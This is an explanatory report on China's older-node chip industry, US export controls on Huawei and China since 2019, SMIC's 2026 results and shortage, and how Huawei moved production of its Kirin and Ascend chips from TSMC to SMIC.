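# China's older-node chip industry and Huawei's AI accelerators

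## Process nodes, AI chips and the restrictions on China

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic used to train and run artificial-intelligence models. The best-known accelerators come from Nvidia, an American company. China's leading designer is Huawei, the telecommunications-equipment maker in Shenzhen, which sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. Since 2019 the United States has cut off first Huawei and then China as a whole from the most advanced foreign chip factories, much of the machinery they use, and the fastest memory. Huawei and its suppliers therefore make accelerators on manufacturing processes less advanced than those of the industry's leaders. China also has a much larger industry that makes simpler chips for cars, appliances and phones, and it faces far fewer restrictions.

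### From design to package

Every chip starts as a set of design files that describe billions of tiny switches, called transistors, and the wires between them. Nvidia and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design subsidiary, both produce such files. A foundry then manufactures the chip to order. TSMC, in Taiwan, runs the most advanced foundries in the world, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China.

The foundry works on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch that pattern into the material beneath and add new metal or insulator. This cycle repeats dozens of times until the transistors and wiring are complete. Printing the finest patterns requires machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193 nm light. Its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which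 no other company sells, use 13.5 nm light and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. SMIC has to make its chips with DUV machines.

After the last layer is finished, saws cut the wafer into dies, which are rectangles of patterned silicon. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts the maximum size of a single logic die (the kind that computes) at about 850 mm². Designers who want more silicon than that place several dies side by side in one package, the sealed object that a customer buys. "Chip" can mean either a die or a package, and production counts are wrong when they mix the two.

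An accelerator's package also holds memory, which comes from a different branch of the industry. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and CXMT in China make DRAM, the working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is a stack of DRAM dies. The stacks sit beside the logic die on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon with dense copper wiring, because logic and memory need thousands of very short connections. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight HBM stacks in this way.

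### What a node name measures

Foundries sell their processes by generation. Each generation, or process node, is usually named in nanometres, and smaller numbers generally mean newer technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, defines a node as a set of design rules and manufacturing techniques, together with transistor characteristics such as feature size. The names once matched a measurable dimension of the transistor, but they stopped doing so long ago. On TSMC's 3 nm processes, even the most closely spaced wires are more than 20 nm apart, centre to centre.

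Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better measure. Epoch AI gives 113 million for N+3, the most advanced process that SMIC has in mass production, and 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process behind Nvidia's Rubin generation. A 400 mm² die, about the size of those in Huawei's current Ascend 950, would hold about 45 billion transistors at N+3's density and about 90 billion at N3P's.

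Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm process, but elsewhere in the same analysis puts it in a class of "5–7 nm" equivalents. If 7 nm and 3 nm were real lengths, TSMC's 3 nm process would fit (7/3)² ≈ 5.4 times as many transistors into the same area as N+3. The actual ratio is 2.0. Density alone doesn't determine a chip's speed, which also depends on its architecture, clock rate, power budget and memory.

"Legacy" and "advanced" are policy terms, and governments define them differently. In US trade policy, a legacy or mature node usually means 28 nm and larger, though some definitions begin at 22 nm. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, forbids recipients to produce below the 28 nm node in China for ten years. According to the Congressional Research Service, Chinese policy treats 28 nm as advanced and encourages foreign investment in it. US export controls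 have, since October 2022, counted logic chips as advanced if they are made at the 16/14 nm generation or below.

Legacy chips made up 88% of global chip sales by volume in 2023 and 40% by value. The policy line between legacy and advanced chips does not mark a technical break. Several experts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that up to 80% of the technology overlaps from one node to the next, so a company that masters 28 nm has already learned much of what the next node requires.

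SMIC's 7 nm class does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It is advanced by the trade definition, and the export controls target it, but it is old compared with TSMC's 3 nm, since TSMC had 7 nm in volume production in 2018. Here, "legacy" and "mature" therefore mean 28 nm and above, while "older node" also includes the 7 nm class when it is compared with the leading edge.

### What an accelerator needs

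Training a model, or running one to answer a user, consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator devotes much of its logic die to arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel. Makers state the units' combined speed for a given number format in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. FP8 numbers take up eight bits and FP4 numbers four, and a chip processes the shorter numbers faster but with less precision. Epoch AI lists peak FP4 speeds of 2 PFLOPS for the Ascend 950 and 13.5 PFLOPS for Nvidia's B300.

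An AI chip's arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data from memory. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same compute die but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB and can read 1.6 terabytes per second, while the 950DT has 144 GB and can read 4 terabytes per second. If a model's parameters fill 100 GB and the chip needs all of them for each new word of an answer, reading them takes at least 62 milliseconds per word on the 950PR and 25 on the 950DT. Huawei therefore intends the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt and does a lot of arithmetic for every byte it moves, and the 950DT for work that depends more on memory.

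Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators, which must keep exchanging results. Their arithmetic units sit idle while data travels between chips, so fast links matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Nvidia connects 72 accelerators in one rack, while Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 across sixteen racks in an attempt to make up for each chip's lower performance.

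Programmers also need software that translates a model into instructions for a particular chip and keeps the chip's processing units busy. Nvidia's is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN, which Epoch AI considers far less mature. Because performance depends on this software, a chip's rated speed is an upper bound on its actual speed. Output is commonly compared in H100-equivalents, which convert peak throughput into a number of H100s, the Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. These figures are also upper bounds because they are based on peak throughput.

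### The restrictions since 2019

A government that wants to keep a rival from making accelerators can restrict access to finished chips, foundries, lithography machines or memory stacks. The United States began with a single company, Huawei. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, placed Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, on a list of companies that nobody may supply with items under US jurisdiction without a licence. The Bureau reviews applications to supply Huawei with a presumption of denial. It based the listing on an indictment that accused Huawei of violating US sanctions on Iran.

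The listing still let TSMC make chips in Taiwan from HiSilicon's designs, because a chip from a Taiwanese factory did not ordinarily count as an American item. The foreign direct product rule closed this gap. Under the text in the Federal Register (2020), a foreign-made chip falls under US law if Huawei designed it and equipment essential to its production is itself the product of specified US technology. Chips already in production could ship until 14 September 2020. Huawei could still buy chips that others had designed until August, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to deals in which Huawei is purchaser, consignee or end user.

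In October 2022 the United States extended its restrictions from one company to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences for sending China high-performance chips, computers that contain them and specified chipmaking equipment, and for supplying Chinese factories that make advanced chips. It also required Americans to have a licence to support such production, even if the goods involved were foreign. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its chips whose links to other chips ran just below the legal speed limit. A further rule, published on 25 October 2023 according to the compliance service Visual Compliance (2023), removed the link-speed test and restricted those versions too.

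A full date in the table is the day a measure took effect, unless marked "published". The other rows give only the month or year.

| Date | Measure | What it cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | Entity Listing of Huawei | US goods, software and technology for Huawei and 68 affiliates |
| From 2019 | Dutch refusal of EUV export licences | ASML's EUV machines, for every factory in China |
| 15 May 2020 | Foreign direct product rule | Foreign foundries that use US-derived equipment to make Huawei's designs |
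| 17 August 2020 | Wider version of the same rule | Foreign-made chips from other designers, where Huawei is a party to the deal |
| 7, 12 and 21 October 2022 | First country-wide chip rule | Chipmaking equipment (7 October), support by Americans (12 October), advanced chips and supercomputer parts (21 October) |
| Published 25 October 2023 | Revised chip and equipment rules | Accelerators that Nvidia had adapted to the 2022 limits; more chipmaking equipment |
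| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rules | HBM stacks, including foreign-made ones; further equipment |
| January 2025 | Foundry due diligence rule | Advanced foundry work for designers without approval, unless the foundry can show that the chip is not a restricted accelerator |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Nothing in practice: Washington dropped enforcement in May 2025 and rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 |
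| Published 30 September 2025 | Affiliates Rule | Supplies to firms that listed companies own by half or more; in suspension from 10 November 2025 to 10 January 2027 |
| 19 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Large-scale use of US chips in foreign data centres by Chinese companies; unlicensed chip exports to five more countries |

The later rows show US policy both tightening and loosening. The Affiliates Rule would have extended restrictions to companies at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by a listed firm. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), a law firm's client note, links the suspension to that autumn's trade deal between the United States and China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) added two months. Beijing extended the suspension of several of its own measures for the same period,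 according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. Restrictions on particular Nvidia chips changed separately. Washington began to require a licence for the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and relented that summer. In December, President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could have the stronger H200.

US restrictions mostly tightened in 2026. In the middle of the year, Beijing criticised guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese firms, though lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that it clarified existing limits more than it added new ones. Until November, a Chinese company could still rent time on restricted chips abroad, for example in Malaysia, without importing any. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security went further with *Addressing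 Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which requires a licence for chips that go to data centres supplying Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power on a large scale. It also requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies.

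The control applies at "large scale", meaning above 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs roughly 2,000 trillion 8-bit (FP8) operations per second, which makes 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s, a small cluster for a frontier developer. The rule also leaves foundries fewer ways to show that an unapproved designer's chip is harmless, which directly affects Chinese designers who still order chips from abroad.

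The table omits two related policies. The US Trade Representative has proposed a tariff on China's legacy chips that stays at 0% until June 2027. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would give allied countries 150 days to match US limits on chipmaking equipment.

### Declared purpose and objection

When the Commerce Department (2019) announced the Huawei listing, Secretary Wilbur Ross spoke of keeping American technology from uses that could undermine national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave far more specific reasons in its 2022 rule, arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, build autonomous military systems, design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its citizens. It justified controls on the whole country by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of joining civilian and defence research, which in its view makes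 it hard to tell where chips will end up. That argument covers much ordinary commerce, and Morrison Foerster describes the long-run aim as limiting China's frontier AI for civilian as well as military purposes.

China rejects the security rationale. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, responding to the November rule, accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security, suppressing China's high-tech industries without justification, and exercising "long-arm jurisdiction", which means using American law against trade between other countries.

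## What China makes on older nodes, and how the business is financed

China's mature-node factories mostly make cheap parts that regulate electricity, run motors and light up screens. Making them has become a large business with heavy state backing. The size of the business is easier to establish than how much it helps Huawei's accelerators.

### The products

Power-management chips convert the voltage from a battery or wall socket into the voltages a device's other chips need. Microcontrollers are small, complete computers that each do one job, such as running a car window or a washing cycle. Display drivers set the brightness of the pixels on a screen, and image sensors turn light into data. Specialty memory holds small amounts of special-purpose data, such as the code a device reads when it starts. Silicon carbide is a compound that conducts heat well and tolerates higher voltages than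 silicon. Power switches in electric cars use it, and the Congressional Research Service also lists avionics, radar and missile guidance among its uses.

Manufacturers improve many of these parts with new materials, better device shapes and better packaging rather than smaller transistors. For example, an AI server's power supply must deliver about 1,000 amperes to an accelerator that draws 1,000 watts at about 1 volt. The heat lost in delivery equals the square of the current times the resistance, so a resistance of a tenth of a milliohm wastes 100 watts. Halving that resistance saves 50 watts, and smaller logic transistors would not lower it. Foundries make many power chips at 90 to 350 nm on 8-inch (200 mm) wafers, according to the Korea Herald article *AI power chip boom revives 8-inch fabs* (Jo, 2026).

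Some of these chips are much easier to replace with a rival's than others. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice*, a study of China's legacy chips with data up to 2023, notes that a microcontroller runs proprietary software and comes in many kinds of package, so a manufacturer that switches supplier has to rework its product around the new chip. Power and analogue chips generally carry no such software, so cheap new capacity threatens the companies that make them sooner.

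### BCD: three kinds of transistor on one die

BCD stands for bipolar, CMOS and DMOS, three kinds of transistor that a foundry can build on the same chip. The chip that monitors an electric car's battery needs all three. If it monitors sixteen lithium cells in series, and each cell reaches about 4.2 volts, the top of the string is about 67 volts above the bottom. The chip still has to measure every cell to within a few thousandths of a volt.

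The DMOS transistors withstand the 67 volts and discharge cells that are fuller than their neighbours. Bipolar transistors, which respond very predictably to temperature, supply a steady reference voltage for the measurements. CMOS transistors, the ordinary kind in digital logic, turn the measurements into numbers and send them to the car's computer. With separate chips, the carmaker would pay for more packages and wiring, and each added connection could fail.

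To combine them, the foundry adds steps to an ordinary CMOS process. Buried layers and deep insulating trenches keep the high-voltage areas from disturbing the measuring circuits. Each DMOS transistor also gets a drift region, a stretch of lightly doped silicon across which the voltage falls gradually. Silicon breaks down at roughly 30 volts per micrometre, so a transistor that blocks 67 volts needs a drift region more than 2 micrometres long, whatever the node. A finer process therefore shrinks the logic, but the power transistor stays about the same size. Engineers gain more by reshaping the drift region so that it carries more current at the same voltage.

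SMIC sells BCD processes for low, medium and high voltages. They are used in battery monitors, isolation chips and smart power switches, among other products, according to *中芯国际赵海军：智能手机和消费电子需求仍较为疲弱* (2026), an account of the company's November earnings call by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The processes support chips up to the highest automotive temperature grade, from −40 to 150 °C. 丰 (2026) explains in *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨*, a trade commentary, that such capacity takes a long time to build and certify. These long lead times became important when demand jumped in 2026.

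### China's share of world capacity

China's share of mature-node manufacturing roughly doubled between 2015 and 2024. The available figures measure slightly different things.

| Year | China's share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 17% | World legacy production, from Rhodium Group |
| 2023 | 31% | The same |
| 2024 | 34% | World mature-node production, from the research firm TrendForce |
| 2026 | 22% | 8-inch capacity of Chinese companies only, a forecast by the industry body SEMI |
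| 2027 | 39% | World legacy capacity, a TrendForce projection |

The 8-inch forecast reported in 快科技's *全球十大晶圆厂中国占3席！* (2026) is 1.7 million wafers a month out of 7.7 million. It can't be used as China's 2026 share of all mature nodes, because China has been building mostly 12-inch lines, whose wafers have 2.25 times the area. Linear interpolation between the 2024 and 2027 figures gives an estimate of about 37% for 2026. Forecasters also disagree on the pace. The Congressional Research Service, using 2024 data from the market researcher IDC, expects a share of just over 38% by 2030, "if not sooner".

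Growth has been fastest at the finer end of the mature range. China's share of the 28–65 nm market rose from 18% in 2020 to 31.5% in 2023, according to IC Insights figures cited by the Congressional Research Service. Rhodium Group found that planned Chinese factories would add 4 million wafers a month (in 8-inch equivalents), compared with 3.3 million in the rest of the world. By May 2026, Chinese foundries accounted for nearly 70% of the expansion in 12-inch mature capacity, according to TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage* (2026).

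### State money and pressure on buyers

In 2014 Beijing published plans for a complete domestic chip industry, which call for Chinese production to meet 80% of Chinese demand by 2030. The same year it set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies and in their individual factories. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024. Local governments often invest alongside it.

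The Congressional Research Service puts announced state funding at over $150 billion, and Rhodium Group uses the same figure for subsidies over a decade. Funding and subsidy are not quite the same, because a fund that buys shares may earn its money back. The subsidy in such a deal is the difference between the fund's terms and those a private investor would demand, which outsiders cannot calculate deal by deal. Its effect is easier to see in how much the companies build. From 2015 to 2022, Chinese foundries spent far more on plant and machinery per dollar of sales than their foreign competitors did. Rhodium Group concedes that some of this is normal for young companies, which have to build factories before they can sell anything.

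The state also boosts demand for domestic chips. It has told state-owned companies to move their computer systems to domestic suppliers by 2027, and it has discouraged purchases from some American firms. Its support for electric cars creates customers for power chips. Private manufacturers such as carmakers also have good reason to want domestic suppliers after seeing the US government cut off Huawei.

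Chinese chipmakers started with a small share of their home market. They supplied about 6% of the country's power chips in 2015 and 23% in 2021, and 14% of its analogue chips in 2022, according to Chinese research firms that Rhodium Group cites. For automotive chips, the share was 10% in 2023. SMIC's recent results suggest that the shift to domestic suppliers has continued. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in November 2026 that demand for computers, cars, industrial equipment and connected devices had barely changed, IT之家 reports. Yet in a single quarter, SMIC's revenue from computers and tablets rose 26%, as did its revenue from industry and cars, while revenue from internet and wearable devices rose 18%. Zhao attributed the growth to customers moving to local supply chains and to processes that SMIC had developed in advance.

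### From price war to shortage

With so many factories under construction, a glut looked likely. In 2023 Chinese foundries began to win customers from GlobalFoundries, Samsung and Taiwan's PSMC by charging less, and foreign competitors reportedly cut their own prices by 10% to 30% in response. South Korea's SK Keyfoundry lost money for two years. In *China's IC Market Flooding*, a commentary from the research firm TechInsights, Hutcheson estimated that China's capacity could in principle meet almost all of the world's demand for mature chips, at a time when factories worldwide were running well below 80% full. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that TrendForce forecast 6% more mature capacity in 2025, utilisation just above 75% and continued pressure on prices.

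Rhodium Group called the evidence of Chinese overcapacity inconclusive, because the established Chinese foundries were using about the same share of their capacity as the world average.

In 2026 there was a shortage instead. Every processor in an AI server needs power chips, microcontrollers and sensors around it, and 丰 estimates dozens of these per AI chip. Meanwhile TSMC and Samsung were closing 8-inch lines to focus on more profitable advanced chips. Jo reports that Samsung halted one line in 2026 and will close its other two by the end of 2030, and that world 8-inch capacity will shrink by 2.4% in 2026. Average 8-inch utilisation at the ten largest foundries rose from about 80% in 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts* (2026).

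The shortage then spread to products that have little to do with AI. Taiwanese foundries switched lines from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, which earn more. Customers who lost capacity moved their orders to China, and Nexchip, a Chinese foundry that specialises in drivers and sensors, ran short too. AI packages also take up older lines directly, because foundries use 65 and 55 nm processes to make the silicon interposers that sit beneath the logic and memory chips.

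The forecasters had counted new Chinese factories and assumed a modest recovery in phones, computers and cars. They missed the power demand of AI servers and how quickly other companies would leave the market. Phones did not cause the shortage, since SMIC's revenue from them fell 8% between the second and third quarters of 2026. The glut and the shortage also partly involve different factories. The squeeze began on 8-inch lines, while China is expanding mostly on 12-inch lines, where TrendForce still saw no severe shortage in May. Low Chinese prices may have hastened the foreign closures, but the returns on advanced chips gave TSMC and Samsung enough reason to close lines anyway.

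Prices for foundry work on 8-inch wafers rose by an average of 5% to 15% in the first half of 2026. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, raised its prices by an average of about 10% to 15% over the year and ran at 102.9% of its nominal capacity in the third quarter, according to *AI拉动中芯、华虹业绩，四季度量价齐升趋势有望延续* (2026) by the business news service Yicai (第一财经). Hua Hong's president, Bai Peng, said that AI had lifted demand for more than half of its products. Chinese makers of power chips also raised prices, after what Li's *China power chip makers raise prices* (2026) describes as years of price wars at the low end.

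New factories can't relieve the shortage quickly. Sought-after chipmaking machines take 16 to 24 months to arrive, and some take longer, according to *中芯国际：明年算力相关芯片供给仍偏紧张* (2026), the financial newspaper 证券时报's report on SMIC's call. Zhao expects supply to be very tight in 2027 and the shortage to last until at least mid-2028. He has an interest in customers believing this, but TrendForce also expects prices to keep rising in 2027. The main risk to both forecasts is that AI spending slows before the new 12-inch lines are full.

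### SMIC's third quarter of 2026

The shortage helped lift SMIC's revenue to a record $3.19 billion, 34% more than a year earlier. The table draws on *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何？* (2026), an analysis by 凤凰网财经, the finance desk of the Chinese portal ifeng.

| SMIC | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.01 billion | $3.19 billion |
| Gross margin | 25.3% | 29.9% |
| Utilisation | 93.7% | 97.3% |
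| Cash from operations | $2.52 billion | $1.18 billion |
| Capital spending | $1.84 billion | $1.09 billion |
| Money put into associated companies | $0.96 billion | $1.31 billion |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of production, and in a foundry it depends heavily on how full the factory is. SMIC's cost of sales included $946 million of depreciation and amortisation, mostly the gradual write-off of machines it had already bought. That was about $312 for each of the 3.03 million wafers it sold (in 8-inch equivalents), against average revenue of $1,008 a wafer. At 75% utilisation, which TrendForce had expected for the industry in 2025, the same total would be about $405 a wafer, and the gross margin would be nine points lower even if prices held. Price wars start because a foundry with idle production lines has a strong incentive to take any order that covers materials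 and labour.

Chinese customers accounted for 90.8% of SMIC's revenue, up from 86.2% a year earlier, while the American share fell from 10.8% to 7.8%. Consumer electronics made up 40.6% of wafer revenue and smartphones 14.3%, while the share from industry and cars rose from 11.9% to 19.3%. SMIC doesn't break down revenue by node, so its AI-related revenue could come from power chips, Huawei's accelerators or both. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Zhao cited BCD, specialty memory and controller chips when explaining the record quarter.

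Profit for SMIC's shareholders was $428 million, more than twice that of a year earlier. It was 10.6% lower than in the second quarter because investment funds in which SMIC holds stakes lost value. Outside shareholders in SMIC's subsidiaries, who have included the Big Fund, took about a third of the group's total profit. SMIC forecasts higher revenue and a gross margin of 26% to 28% for the fourth quarter.

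### The link to advanced chips

The Congressional Research Service argues that China can use its position in older-node chips to advance its capabilities. Making these chips could help by earning cash, training engineers and giving Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment customers.

Across the second and third quarters, SMIC's operations brought in $3.70 billion in cash, and it spent $5.19 billion on plant, machinery and unnamed associated companies. Operations covered about 71% of that spending, so the rest had to come from savings, borrowing or other investors. Mature chips surely contribute to the operating cash, since BCD and controller chips drove the record quarter, but SMIC's accounts don't show that they subsidise 7 nm-class chips. The advanced chips could even be subsidising the mature ones if Huawei pays enough for scarce advanced wafers.

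The argument about engineers rests on the large overlap in technology between neighbouring nodes. SMIC makes both its 7 nm-class and mature chips on DUV machines, and people who keep such machines running at 97% utilisation learn skills that carry over. But no published data show how many engineers move between the two kinds of work, and some of the skills differ. A specialist in drift regions for 67-volt transistors still has to learn to align several exposures within a few nanometres.

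Mature production brings in money for research, but it can also take up machine time that research needs. Zhao said that urgent orders in the third quarter had led SMIC to slow down its engineering and development wafers, 第一财经 reports. This raised utilisation and profit, and SMIC planned to run more development wafers in the fourth quarter. He didn't say which processes were delayed.

The case is somewhat better for local machine makers. According to Ma, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment says its lithography machines have processed more than 10 million wafers on the production lines of leading Chinese manufacturers. If that is right, older nodes have given the company the long production runs it needs to find and fix faults. But the machines are the simpler "dry" type, and their success on mature chips doesn't show that the company can build the machines needed for 7 nm-class chips.

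Commentators draw very different conclusions from the same good year. Xiang Ligang, a Beijing analyst whom Ma quotes, thinks the gap with the international frontier is "no longer wide". Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, draws a narrower conclusion from the results for the first half of 2026. In Hsiao's view, Chinese foundries can fill their factories, raise prices and make money on mature nodes, largely by selling to Chinese customers, but they still lag in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the leading edge. The financial evidence fits Hsiao's reading better, because SMIC's revenue and margin don't measure how far it is behind TSMC.

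### Dependence, Nexperia and tariffs

Foreign governments worry more about depending on this business's products than about its profits. The Nexperia dispute in 2025 showed how quickly a shortage of very simple parts can stop a car factory. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes diodes and basic transistors, many of which sell for a few cents. Most of its wafers came from European factories, but plants in China, mainly one in Dongguan, packaged about 70% of its finished chips.

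On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself a veto over Nexperia's major decisions. It feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe. An Amsterdam court suspended him a week later. On 4 October Beijing blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in China. Carmakers ran low on chips within weeks, and Honda halted a factory in Mexico. Beijing began to allow civilian shipments again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

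The weak point was packaging, so a European factory for 28 nm wafers would not have helped. Carmakers could buy similar diodes elsewhere, but they have to test and approve each replacement first. Those who fear Chinese coercion saw the episode as confirmation that Beijing will withhold cheap components in a political dispute. It had already done something similar with gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. After it imposed export licensing in August 2023, shipments to most countries recovered, but those to the United States and the Netherlands stayed at zero, according to Rhodium Group. Beijing says the Dutch government started the Nexperia dispute by seizing control of a Chinese-owned company.

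The United States has turned to Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. In December 2025 it found that China's practices in mature-node chips met this standard. It cited state control of the industry, anticompetitive practices and efforts to make other countries dependent on China, which it concluded had undercut investment in the United States. It imposed a new tariff, set at 0% until June 2027 while the two governments negotiate. This comes on top of a 50% duty on Chinese semiconductors that has applied since January 2025 under an earlier Section 301 case.

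Supporters of a higher tariff argue first that it would encourage investment in mature-node factories outside China. A company planning such a factory has to expect competitors that can accept low returns for years, and this competition can lead to losses like SK Keyfoundry's. If such companies give up, customers who later want another supplier will find none. A tariff would assure investors that some of the market will stay open to them, which supporters consider worth some extra cost today.

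Opponents reply that a tariff on chips misses most Chinese chips, which usually enter America already soldered into other products. A 50% duty adds 50 cents to a one-dollar chip imported on its own, but nothing to the same chip inside a controller from Mexico. Congress could close this gap with a tariff on the Chinese chips inside finished goods, an option the Congressional Research Service lists. Importers would then have to know the origin of every small part in their products, and consumers would probably pay some of the duty. Carmakers also object that restrictions would raise their costs before other suppliers are ready.

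Chinese foundries that raise prices by 10% or more during the shortage are hard to accuse of flooding the market, although their new 12-inch lines could bring oversupply back. Higher prices are also drawing investment outside China without a tariff. South Korea's DB HiTek plans to expand from 154,000 wafers a month to 200,000 by 2028, and Jo reports that SK Keyfoundry is expanding too. But little of that capacity will be ready by June 2027, when the 0% tariff rate ends. Zhao expects supply to be very tight that year.

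## How Huawei went from designing chips to organising their production

Until 2020, TSMC manufactured nearly all of the advanced chips that Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed. When US rules ended this, Huawei had to help build up Chinese companies that could take over the manufacturing. It took three years to get a competitive phone chip from a Chinese foundry, and longer to get large AI chips in quantity.

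### A large customer of TSMC

About 90% of HiSilicon's sales went to its parent, Huawei, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei's HiSilicon chip division achieves something no Chinese firm has done before*. HiSilicon's sales reached $2.67 billion in the first quarter of 2020, which placed it among the world's ten largest semiconductor companies. TSMC made its Kirin phone processors, base-station chips, Kunpeng server processors and first Ascend accelerators. Counterpoint Research lists the Ascend 910 at 7 nm. Huawei launched that chip in 2019, when Nvidia's best accelerator was still on a 12 nm process, so Huawei had the manufacturing advantage for some months.

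Huawei's share of TSMC's revenue rose from 5% in 2017 to 14% in 2019, second only to Apple's. Caixin Global (2020) reported that TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May 2020. TSMC's share price still rose almost 50% between May and late July, partly because its rival Intel had stumbled, according to *Semiconductors are a weapon in the U.S.-China trade war* (Barrett, 2020).

Huawei had no comparable replacement for TSMC. It had begun to move some production to SMIC, but SMIC had introduced its 14 nm process only in late 2019, when TSMC was already working on 5 nm (SoyaCincau, 2020).

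### Three years on stockpiles

Huawei collected as many chips as it could before the September deadline. It ordered 15 million 5 nm Kirin chips, mainly for that year's flagship phones, and received 8.8 million, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*.

Huawei was still using chips made by TSMC more than three years after TSMC had to stop shipping to it. In December 2023 Huawei launched a laptop, the Qingyun L540, with a 5 nm processor called the Kirin 9006C. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, a teardown, identified TSMC as the manufacturer, so the processor was not evidence that SMIC had reached 5 nm. The teardown dated the packaging to week 35 of 2020, about two weeks before shipments had to stop. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #HiSilicon* suggests that Huawei had stockpiled the chips, which fits the dates.

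A stockpile could supply a niche laptop for years, but not a phone business that had been selling many millions of handsets. Huawei sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020 and bought 4G-only Qualcomm processors for its later flagship phones.

### Learning on phone chips

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro without naming its processor. TechInsights took the phone apart and found the Kirin 9000S, which SMIC had made on N+2, a 7 nm-class process. Huawei followed it with the Kirin 9010 and 9020 in 2024 and the Kirin 9030, made on SMIC's newer N+3 process, in late 2025. The later Kirin 9050 uses LogicFolding, Huawei's method of splitting a chip's circuits across bonded layers.

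According to a common account of Huawei's recovery, SMIC learned by making Huawei's phone chips before it attempted large AI chips. The Kirin 9000S phone chip measures about 107 mm², while each of the two logic dies in the Ascend 910C AI chip measures about 665 mm². A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 600 of the phone dies or 80 of the AI dies. If defects fall evenly across the wafer, an AI die has about six times as many as a phone die. An immature process can therefore produce a useful number of working phone chips but hardly any working AI chips.

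Small dies also make it easier for engineers to work out what went wrong. A failed phone die narrows the fault's location to about one square centimetre of the wafer, while a failed AI die narrows it only to six or seven. With hundreds of test results per wafer, engineers can see whether failures cluster at the edge, repeat in the same spot or follow a particular machine. Phones sell in the millions, so the factory keeps running wafers and collecting results while customers pay for the chips. The lessons also apply to AI chips because they use the same transistors, wiring rules and machines.

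Part of this account is well supported. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) found that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors made better business sense while yields on large dies were poor. Huawei then made its AI dies smaller. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably chose this design to improve yield. The product order also fits this account, since the Kirin 9030 reached customers on N+3 shortly before the Ascend 950PR entered mass production on the same process.

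The claim that data from phone chips raised Ascend yields is an inference, since neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields by product. Huawei also needed something to sell, which is a simpler reason to make phone chips first. On N+3, the phone and Ascend chips also came very close together. Wafers spend months in a factory, so SMIC must have been preparing the Ascend 950 while the first Kirin 9030s were still in production.

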